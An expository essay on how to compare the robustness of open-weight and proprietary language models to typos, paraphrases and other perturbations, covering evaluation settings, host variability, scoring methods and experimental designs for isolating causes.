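Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally study the deployed systems, because hundreds of millions of people use products such as ChatGPT. If a single result shows that a product gives dangerous advice when a question contains a typo, it matters even if nobody can say which component failed.

The company whose customers type carelessly also doesn't need to know which component helps. But it should test the version it will use, since a developer's chat website and programming interface may have different components.

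The company should then compare two products. Michaelov and colleagues consider it generally inappropriate to compare a closed product that can search the internet with a language model on its own. The company could give the open-weight model the same search tool and spelling corrector and compare the complete systems. It would learn which system to buy, but not why one did better.

### What a tester can equalise

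A tester can't remove a product's hidden components, but can control or report many other differences. Epoch AI warns that differences in benchmark setup and model access make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. In tests of agents, it finds that the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, has a huge effect, especially on weaker models. Testing each model with a different scaffold could therefore create a gap in clean or perturbed accuracy.

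A model's **reasoning budget** is how much text it may generate before it answers. *Brittlebench* ran GPT-5 at its minimal setting, which may have lowered the model's scores. The "high" settings of two products can produce different amounts of reasoning, so it is better to test each product at several settings and report its average output length.

Length limits can also create a false drop. Suppose a model would get 90% right on both versions of a test, but the limit cuts off 2% of its answers to clean questions and 8% of its answers to altered ones, which are longer. If the cut-off answers count as wrong and are otherwise typical, its scores are 88.2% and 82.8%. The 5.4-point drop comes entirely from the limit, so the tester should report how many answers the limit cut off in each version.

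**Temperature.** Testers cannot always use the same temperature for both models. Kimi, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, enforces a temperature of 1.0 on its own interface when the model reasons before answering (*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, 2026). Someone who runs the weights independently can choose 0, which usually makes answers more consistent. Michaelov and colleagues add that closed models don't offer fully repeatable output at any setting. When temperatures differ, the tester should run each question several times with the same wording and measure how often the answers change.

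**Prompt format and answer extraction.** Both models should receive the same instructions and the same number of worked examples, because worked examples more than doubled the effect of typos on Qwen 3 32B. If a model comments on the typos before answering, software built to read a single letter may miss a correct answer. The tester should count unreadable answers separately for clean and altered questions and check a sample by hand.

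The report should give the exact model name, the interface, the test dates and, for an open-weight model, the host or the software and hardware used.

#### Clean scores from another source

If clean scores come from a public leaderboard and only the altered questions are tested, the drop will include the effect of every difference between the two setups. According to an appendix to *How far behind are open models?*, written by Claude Opus 4.7 and lightly edited by people, only six of the study's 17 benchmarks had comparable results from a single independent evaluator. About 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers' own reports, which used varying numbers of worked examples.

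Most of the GPQA scores that developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 were close to Epoch AI's own results, so self-reported scores are not necessarily inflated. But even a small difference matters when measuring robustness. Claude Opus 4.5's average largest drop in *Brittlebench* was 2.6 points, so a clean score that is 2 points too high would raise it to 4.6. The safest approach is to run the clean and perturbed versions with the same setup, much as Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings across models.

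### Why answer probabilities and written answers don't mix

In some benchmarks, the model doesn't write an answer. In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) scored science questions from ARC by adding each option to the question and calculating the probability the model assigned to that text. They divided the logarithm of this probability by the option's length and took the option with the highest result as the model's answer. They scored CommonsenseQA in a similar way, and for TruthfulQA they used the probabilities to judge each option true or false.

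This method needs probabilities for text the tester chooses, which the interfaces for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide. Qian and colleagues therefore tested 13 open-weight models on all four of their benchmarks but the two proprietary models only on GSM8K, where models write out their solutions. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered such probabilities since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old. Some interfaces give probabilities for the text the model produced, but not for the options it didn't produce.

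If a tester scores the open-weight model by probabilities and the proprietary one by its written answers, the two scores measure different things. Scoring by probabilities always yields a valid option, but a model that writes its answer can ignore the instructions or run out of space. Michaelov and colleagues also point out that turning a probability test into a written question favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which could exaggerate the performance of closed ones.

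Typos worsen the mismatch between probability scores and written answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option, "photosynthesis", a score of −0.5 per character and a wrong option −0.6. The correct option wins. A typo in it makes it less probable, and its score might fall to −1.0. The wrong option then wins, even if the model would have picked the right letter in a written test despite the typo. If the options contain typos, a tester should compare written answers from both models, or use probabilities only to compare open-weight models with one another.

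On GSM8K, where the scoring was the same, Qian and colleagues replaced the numbers in each question. GPT-4o's score fell from 81.6% to 62.1%, a relative drop of 24%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 75.1% to 46.3%, or 38%. They report that the closed models had the smallest relative drops, but in their own results the open-weight DeepSeekMath 7B fell from 60.8% to 38.3%, a relative drop of 37%, slightly smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

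GPT-3.5 Turbo held up better than Llama 3 8B Instruct, which started at 75.8% and fell to 39.4%. But as in GSM-Symbolic, harder arithmetic could explain part of the difference. For example, a question about saving pocket money for 5 days became one about 76 days.

### Open-weight models on someone else's servers

Many testers use a hosting company instead of running an open-weight model themselves. The host may change settings, run faulty software or quantise the weights, which means storing them with less precision to save money. *How far behind are open models?* explains that testers with private benchmarks often choose outside hosts that promise not to keep their data. Any loss of quality caused by the host makes the open-weight model look weaker than it is.

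An open model's score can depend heavily on which company hosts it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Epoch AI tested the open-weight GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. The causes included empty or shortened responses, length limits lower than advertised, and settings that hosts passed on incorrectly.

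Kimi's developer found something similar when users reported odd benchmark scores. Wrong decoding settings caused many of these, but differences between its own interface and those of other hosts were also widespread. The company competes with these hosts because it sells access to its models, but it has published tests that others can use to check its claim. They include long problems meant to reveal faults that short ones don't expose.

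More recent figures for a popular model are better. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, a Chinese-language comparison of 11 hosts, includes an index of accuracy on three benchmarks relative to a reference endpoint, with listed figures from 95% to 101%. This suggests that choosing a host carefully can avoid most of the loss, at least on clean questions.

#### How a host can change a drop

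Random failures lower both scores by the same proportion. If a host loses 5% of O's responses, O's clean accuracy falls from 60% to 57% and its perturbed accuracy from 51% to about 48.5%. The relative drop stays at 15%, while the absolute drop shrinks slightly. If the host instead cuts off long answers, and perturbed questions lead to longer ones, both the relative and absolute drops grow.

The worst case is running the clean questions through one host and the altered questions through another. With the hosts in the GLM-4.6 test, this could create a 40-point difference even if the questions were identical. Services that choose a host automatically for each request carry a similar risk, so the tester should use the same host for the whole test.

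#### Checking whether a host serves the right model

An outsider can't tell from a model's name whether a host is running the published weights unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, tested a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service and six others. They sent each service the same 12 short prompts many times and compared the frequency of each answer with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own interface. On their scale, where zero means no measurable difference, DeepSeek's service scored −0.0007 and the others scored between 0.12 and 0.57. All six differences were statistically significant.

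These differences had little detectable association with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, so a host can change a model's outputs without much effect on its accuracy on short questions. Longer tasks may be affected more. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents, one service's pass rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks that required the least output to 13.6% on the quarter that required the most. But long tasks may just be harder, and the gap between this service and the comparison results did not grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues call the result exploratory. They work at Tencent, whose cloud business competes with some of the hosts.

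A deviation doesn't prove that a host cheated. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested 26 honest services and stresses that there is no single standard way to serve a model. Its method for finding hosts that secretly answer some requests with a different model detected substitution of 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms in no more than 6.9% of tests of any honest service. *Token Arena* (2026) distinguishes hosts that openly label a quantised version from those that offer an altered model under the original name. A tester can include a labelled version as a separate model, but should exclude an altered model offered under the original name.

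### What developers' disclosures leave unknown

Running the weights directly removes the host from the comparison, but it doesn't reveal how the model was trained. Outsiders can search the training data for test questions only if the developer releases it, as Olmo 3's developer did. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a model that makes predictions from tables. The model scored 99.6% on a dataset about women's employment, and they found examples from that dataset word for word in the training data.

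Even here, the search covered only the last part of training, because Tabula-8B started from Llama 3 8B, whose training data Meta has not released.

A researcher with access to the full training set could also look for signs of robustness training by counting misspelled questions or finding pairs of questions that differ only in wording.

Developers disclose some relevant details. Anthropic's published system prompts show some of what Claude receives besides the user's question, and Kimi's developer lists the temperature and length limits behind its benchmark scores. These details help outsiders interpret a test, but they don't describe training for robustness. Michaelov and colleagues argue that the extra information developers provide about closed models generally doesn't solve the problems the paper identifies.

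Suppose P's developer announced that it had trained P on "noisy inputs". Readers would not know whether this meant ordinary typos or deliberate attacks, how much noisy text the developer used, whether it resembled the benchmark's perturbations, or how P would have performed without it. If O's developer said nothing, O might still have had such training. Researchers could test whether such training affects robustness by training a model with and without noisy inputs, but only P's developer could run that experiment on P.

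### Using proprietary scores as an upper reference

Researchers can still include proprietary models without treating them as like-for-like baselines. Michaelov and colleagues suggest using a high score from a closed model as an upper baseline, "however unstable", because it shows that some system can reach that level.

*RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) compares open and proprietary models in a system that watches part of an instructional video and plans the remaining steps. The paper's open 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.6% on familiar datasets and 46.1% on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.3% and 69.7%. The paper puts the proprietary results in a separate table and describes them as "not a fair comparison", although both kinds of model received written summaries of the videos from the same program.

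Seminara and colleagues urge caution because they believe the proprietary models are roughly a hundred times larger than theirs, and because they can't see what data those models were trained on. GPT-5.4-mini did better on the supposedly unfamiliar datasets than on the others, which could be a sign of contamination, but they had no way to check.

The same approach works for perturbed accuracy. If P gets 81% of misspelled questions right, developers of open-weight models know that this level is possible. P's 9-point drop does not set a limit, because a much weaker model could lose fewer points. A table that uses P as an upper reference should therefore show its clean and perturbed accuracy, with the version, date and settings, and not present its drop as the best available.

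## Which experiments can isolate a robustness mechanism?

Outsiders can't change one design or training choice in P and keep everything else the same, but they can run that experiment on models they control and then ask how far the result applies to P. Image researchers had to study CLIP this way because OpenAI released the model's weights but not its training images.

### How researchers traced CLIP's robustness to its data

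CLIP learned from 400 million web images and the text that came with them. It had high effective robustness, meaning it scored well above what its clean accuracy predicted. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on the new photographs of ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6.

Because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, the surplus alone did not reveal its cause. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five candidates:

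- the number of training images
- the kind of images, or training distribution
- the text that accompanied the images during training
- the text prompts used at test time, such as "a photo of a dog"
- contrastive training, which teaches a model to represent matching pairs, such as a picture and its caption, in similar ways

To test the effect of training text, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with these captions, in the style of CLIP, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting the caption-trained model from CLIP's language component, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

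Fang and colleagues then kept the images and removed most of the text. A CLIP-style model trained on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC was more robust than ImageNet models. For comparison, they took a model trained on the same pictures without captions and taught it the ImageNet categories using only the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one category. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP-style model. The two models had similar effective robustness.

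The other candidates explained the robustness no better. Some of the more than a hundred prompt combinations tested increased effective robustness, but only by lowering clean accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. To assess the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies, including the one by Taori and colleagues, in which models trained on smaller random samples stayed on the line. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause.

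For the models that Fang and colleagues tested, this is strong evidence that captions are not the source of robustness. For CLIP itself, the conclusion is an inference, because nobody outside OpenAI could retrain it on different parts of its 400 million images. A factor that makes no difference with half a million images might still matter at that scale. Fang and colleagues also credit the diversity of the training data, but they compared whole datasets, which differ in other ways too.

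Shi and colleagues later found that the YFCC models' advantage mostly disappears when the clean test comes from YFCC, which raises a further doubt about how much the data explains. The comparison of captions with labels avoids this problem because both models learned from the same photographs.

### Which designs say the most about language models?

The table ranks five designs by how precisely they can identify a cause.

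| Design | What differs | What a difference in robustness can show |
|---|---|---|
| One open model with and without an intervention | Only the intervention, if there is a proper control | The intervention changes that model's robustness |
| One setting switched in a proprietary system | The setting and anything the developer has tied to it | The setting changes that system's robustness |
| Base and instruction-tuned versions of one open model | Everything in the later training | Something in the later training matters |
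| Successive versions from one developer | Data, training and sometimes size or architecture | Something the developer changed matters |
| Open and proprietary models from one developer | Almost everything | The two models differ |

#### The same open model with and without an intervention

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared several remedies on Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5 Large. They altered the instruction that comes before each test item, using typos ("Evaluane the sentiment") or replacement words ("Estimating the emotion"). They searched for the changes that did the most damage, so their test is closer to an attack than to ordinary carelessness. These are the average relative drops in accuracy:

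| Intervention | Typos | Replacement words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model repairs the instruction before using it, in up to five rounds | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| A fine-tuned copy does the repairs | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several rewrites of the instruction | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Training to represent clean and altered instructions alike | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Software replaces important words to make the text more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

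The interventions hardly changed accuracy on clean instructions, so differences in baseline capability can't explain the results. The untrained repair step works without changing the language model's weights, much like the spelling corrector in front of O.

An experiment on fine-tuning also needs a control group that receives the same training without perturbations. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports this comparison for models that write programs. The average relative drop was 78.2% for the original models, 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.2% after fine-tuning on perturbed examples. Without the control group, the perturbed examples would have appeared to reduce the drop by 70 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 65.4 of those points, and the perturbations account for the other 4.6.

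The ordinary and perturbed versions of CodeLlama 7B solved 37.9% and 37.5% of tasks at the first attempt. Their relative drops were 17.4% and 12.0%. Because the baselines are so close, the difference between the drops is unlikely to come from general skill.

An intervention meant to improve robustness can also raise clean accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters achieved their best clean MMLU scores (66.0% and 78.6%) after training in which every instruction was perturbed. A smaller drop under perturbation may then come from greater skill. To control for this, researchers can save copies of each model throughout training and compare those with the same clean accuracy.

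#### Switching one setting in a proprietary system

Changing a setting is the closest an outsider can get to an experiment on P. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning. The drop was smaller with reasoning, and higher clean accuracy explained most of that difference. But a setting may have other effects that only the developer knows about. Turning reasoning off, for example, could also send the question to another model or change the length limit.

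#### Base and instruction-tuned versions

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh tested models on altered instructions from IFEval, a test of following precise requests, and concluded that instruction-tuned models were more robust than base models. But the alterations changed what the model had to do, for example by asking for four answers instead of two. Instruction tuning teaches models to follow new requests, so this is mainly a test of capability.

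Their typo tests on MMLU fit the definition of a perturbation better, and they show no consistent advantage. These are the results with typos in half the words:

| Model | Base: clean accuracy | Base: drop (points) | Tuned: clean accuracy | Tuned: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.6% | 5.0 | 56.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.8% | 3.4 | 50.2% | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 5.8 | 68.0% | 7.1 |
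| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 6.4 | 59.6% | 5.7 |

The tuned version lost less in two pairs and more in the other two. The two Mistral models started with almost the same score, but their drops differed by only 0.7 points, and repeating the MMLU tests with new random typos gave average standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point. Even a clear result would not show which part of the later training caused it, because that training may include new data, a new prompt format and several training methods.

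#### Models from the same developer

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems. They added between one sentence and twice as many sentences as the original problem had. Some were factual statements without numbers, while others came from different GSM8K problems and usually contained numbers.

Their results include two generations of Alibaba's mathematics models. Adding the largest number of sentences from other problems lowered Qwen2-Math 7B's accuracy from 88.0% to 63.7% and Qwen2.5-Math 7B's from 94.1% to 67.3%. The newer model scored higher both with and without the added sentences, but its accuracy fell more in absolute, relative and log-odds terms. An upgrade can therefore improve accuracy on perturbed problems without any sign of greater robustness.

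Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B fell from 81.3% to 32.1% in the same test, while its proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 96.4% to 93.1%. This difference is large by any common measure, but the comparison isn't controlled, even though both models come from Google. Gemini belongs to a later generation, its size is undisclosed, and the researchers could test it only as a product.

### Does the advantage carry over to new kinds of change?

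If a developer trained P specifically on typos, P should have a large surplus on typos and a smaller one on paraphrases or stray quotation marks. Greater general skill should help more evenly across all three. So outsiders who can't see the training can use the pattern of results as a clue to the cause.

In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the unmodified model repaired its own instructions and removed about 80% of the damage from typos but only 28% of the damage from replacement words. The model had received no training aimed at typos, so a gap like this is not enough to show that a model was trained to handle them. A misspelling is easy to recognise as an error, whereas "emotion" is still a correctly spelled word when it replaces "sentiment".

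The fine-tuned copy removed about 60% of the damage from both kinds of change. It had trained on 2,900 pairs of altered and original texts, some from PromptBench, a collection that also supplied the instructions for the test. The improvement could reflect general skill, but the training may have covered both kinds of change, so we can infer little from the result about how the method would handle an unfamiliar one.

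A proper test would train one copy of an open model on text with typos and another on the same text without them, then evaluate both on kinds of changes that neither saw in training. Some should resemble typos, such as doubled letters, and others should be quite different, such as paraphrases. If the typo-trained copy's advantage disappears on the less similar changes, the training taught something specific. If the advantage remains, the training may have taught a broader skill, and an evenly spread surplus in P would no longer be evidence against targeted training.

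The strength of each change also affects the comparison. In the Rasch example, suppose typos add 0.5 to the difficulty and stray spaces add only 0.1. Raising a model's clean accuracy from 60% to 90% then reduces the accuracy lost to typos by 6.9 points and the accuracy lost to stray spaces by 1.5 points. Because the typos are stronger, general skill seems to help mainly with them. A tester should match the kinds of change by how much they lower the reference models' log-odds, or measure a separate surplus for each kind.

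Sometimes the pattern of results clearly rules out general skill as the whole explanation. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at five levels. The scores below give more weight to answers on heavily altered problems.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini (proprietary) | Phi-4 mini (open-weight) |
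|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Longer, padded problems | 0.65 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o mini was much better at handling noise, but Phi-4 mini overtook it when the problems contained extra text, so no single ranking of robustness fits both results. The cause could be training or scoring. The scoring software took the last number in a reply if it couldn't find an answer in the requested format, and the extra text may have made GPT-4o mini's replies harder to read correctly.

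### A higher start or a slower decline?

Testers can also make a perturbation gradually stronger. The curves for two equally sensitive models can have quite different shapes. Suppose each step adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every question, as in the Rasch example:

| Model | Clean | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 90% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 76.8% | 66.8% | 54.9% |
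| Starts at 60% | 60.0% | 47.6% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

The stronger model seems to hold steady at first and then decline faster and faster, while the weaker one drops immediately and then levels off. Plotted in log-odds, the two curves are parallel straight lines.

A tester can distinguish a higher starting score from a slower decline by finding the difficulty at which the better model has fallen to the other's starting score, then comparing how much each model declines from that score. In the example, both models fall from 60% to 47.6% with another 0.5 of difficulty, so the better model started higher but did not decline more slowly. If it had lost less than the other from 60%, it would have been declining more slowly. Because both declines start from the same score, absolute and relative drops lead to the same conclusion.

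We can try this with the results from Sun and colleagues. GPT-4o started at 96.3%. Adding one sentence from another problem lowered its score to 94.3%, almost exactly where Qwen2.5-Math 7B started, and further sentences lowered it only to 92.2%. Qwen fell from 94.1% to 84.5% with one added sentence and to 67.3% with more. GPT-4o's initial lead of 2.2 points is far too small to explain this difference.

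The comparison assumes that each added sentence causes a similar loss, but the first one caused almost half of GPT-4o's total loss. Even so, Qwen lost more than six times as many points overall. The cause is unknown, since GPT-4o may differ from Qwen in size, training and the software around it. Contamination may also contribute, because the added sentences came from other GSM8K problems, and a model that had memorised those problems might start solving the wrong one.

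A model can appear to degrade more on harder tasks because it starts from a lower score. OpenAI's o3 lost 3.5 points on GSM8K and 8 points on AIME25, a set of competition problems. Sun and colleagues concluded that commercial models degrade more as problems get harder. In log-odds, however, o3 fell more on GSM8K (0.89) than on AIME25 (0.63). Its GSM8K score started closer to 100%, where the same drop in log-odds takes away fewer points.

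Averaging different perturbations can also create a misleading curve. In Golsefid's combined results, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini falls from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the highest level. That level includes questions with an impossible premise, which a model should refuse to answer. All three proprietary models scored 7% to 8% on these. Of the six kinds of change that kept the original answer, only conflicting instructions reduced o4-mini's accuracy to less than 80% of its baseline.

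Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the level at which it first falls below 80% of its own baseline, and considers this comparable between models of different ability. But the drop in log-odds needed to reach that threshold depends on the baseline. o4-mini has to fall from 98% to 78.4%, a drop of 2.6 in log-odds, while Phi-4 mini has to fall from 72.3% to 57.8%, a drop of 0.64. If a perturbation lowered both models' log-odds equally, Phi-4 mini would collapse much sooner.

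### Do larger models resist false hints because they memorised the answers?

Samsami and colleagues investigated why larger models cope better with misleading information. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four open-weight families, adding a line such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions when A was wrong. The test therefore measures resistance to deception rather than to harmless changes of wording.

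The table shows the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models before and after the false hint. SciQ consists of school-level science questions, and LogiQA 2 tests logical reasoning.

| Benchmark | 8B: clean | 8B: false hint | 70B: clean | 70B: false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 97% | 79% | 97% | 93% |
| MMLU | 68% | 14% | 82% | 58% |
| GPQA | 36% | 0% | 42% | 3% |
| LogiQA 2 | 55% | 29% | 71% | 32% |

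Samsami and colleagues ran two checks on whether larger models ignoring hints could explain the result. First, they gave the models true hints, and on MMLU all eight then scored at least 98%. Second, they told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose. The larger model obeyed more often in most families, though not in Gemma. The second check partly measures skill, because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. But together the checks make it unlikely that the larger models were simply ignoring the prompt.

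To test memorisation, Samsami and colleagues removed the question from each MMLU item and left only the answer options. Seven of the eight models still scored clearly above the guessing rate of 25%, which could mean that the models had seen the questions in training. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 8B on the MMLU test questions for 50 rounds and compared it with DCLM-7B, a model guaranteed not to have seen them. As more of each question was removed, both models' scores fell similarly but stayed above the guessing rate.

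This shows that a model can score above chance without the question even if it hasn't memorised the test. The options may contain clues, for example when only one is a true statement. But it doesn't show whether memorisation helps against false hints, because these two models weren't tested with them. The direct experiment would be to give Llama 8B false hints before and after training it on the answers. Samsami and colleagues accept that they can't entirely rule out memorisation, but favour the explanation that larger models weigh the hint against their existing knowledge.

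The scores suggest that whether a model rejects false hints depends on how well it knows the material. Llama 70B rejected most false hints on SciQ but almost none on GPQA. On LogiQA 2, the larger model's score dropped more in all four families, in both absolute and relative terms. The best evidence that size matters beyond its effect on clean accuracy comes from SciQ, where both Llama models had a clean accuracy of 97%. Even there, the larger model may have been more certain of the answers that both got right.

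### A protocol for P and O

Suppose a team wants to know whether P has a mechanism that protects it against typos. The first three steps look for a surplus and its pattern, and the others test possible causes:

1. Write about 3,000 new questions and give P, O and a set of reference models both clean and misspelled versions. Use fixed model versions, and mix clean and misspelled questions in random order. Add a second clean test in another style to check whether familiarity distorts the baseline.
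2. Raise the share of misspelled words from 10% to 40% in equal steps.
3. Repeat the test with paraphrases, padding and irrelevant sentences, as well as a pattern of typing errors invented after P's release.
4. Turn off P's search, tools and memory, then run it at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.
5. Ask P to copy misspelled sentences exactly, with O as a comparison.
6. Train two copies of O on the same questions, one with clean text and one with typos.

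The new typing errors are useful because P's developer can't have trained on that exact pattern. Asking P to copy sentences containing these errors tests for a hidden spelling corrector. If P reproduces every error, no component corrected those sentences before they reached the language model. If P returns them corrected, the result is ambiguous, because the language model may have made the corrections.

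Suppose the reference models predict a score of 77% for P on misspelled questions. P's actual score of 81% is then 4 points higher than predicted. The line used earlier predicted 84.5%, so under that prediction P would have no excess score to explain, though it could still have a protective mechanism.

In the training experiment, suppose both copies of O score 66% on clean questions. On misspelled questions, the copy trained on clean text scores 58% and the copy trained on typos scores 63%, so the typos account for 5 points. Comparing the typo-trained copy with the original O, which scored 51%, would show a 12-point gain, but 7 of those points come from the extra training rather than the typos. If both copies score the same on paraphrases, the benefit of the typos is specific to spelling.

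| Result | What it would support | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| P is on the reference line for every kind of change | Baseline capability explains P's lead | Whether P and the reference models had similar robustness training |
| P beats the line only on typos | Something specific to typos | Whether it is training, a corrector or the model's own repairs |
| P beats the line by a similar amount in log-odds on every kind | A broad cause | Whether it is varied training data, hidden reasoning or a clean score that is too low |
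| P declines more slowly than O from the same accuracy | A real difference in sensitivity | What causes it |
| The surplus disappears at the lowest reasoning setting | Reasoning contributes to the surplus | Whether the setting also changes other components |
| Training on typos gives O a similar surplus | Such training is enough to produce the effect | Whether P's developer used it |

The strongest evidence that training on typos made P robust would combine several of these results. P's surplus would appear mainly on typos and persist at every reasoning setting, P would copy misspellings exactly, and the trained copy of O would show the same pattern. This would still be an inference like the one Fang and colleagues made about CLIP, because it would show only that such training could have made P robust.

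Only the developer's records could confirm whether P's training data included misspelled questions like those in the test. They could also show which components handled the team's requests on the test dates, and whether near copies of older benchmark questions had raised P's clean scores on those benchmarks. Even with the records, the team might not be able to tell how much training on misspelled questions helped, because the developer may never have trained a comparison model on clean text.
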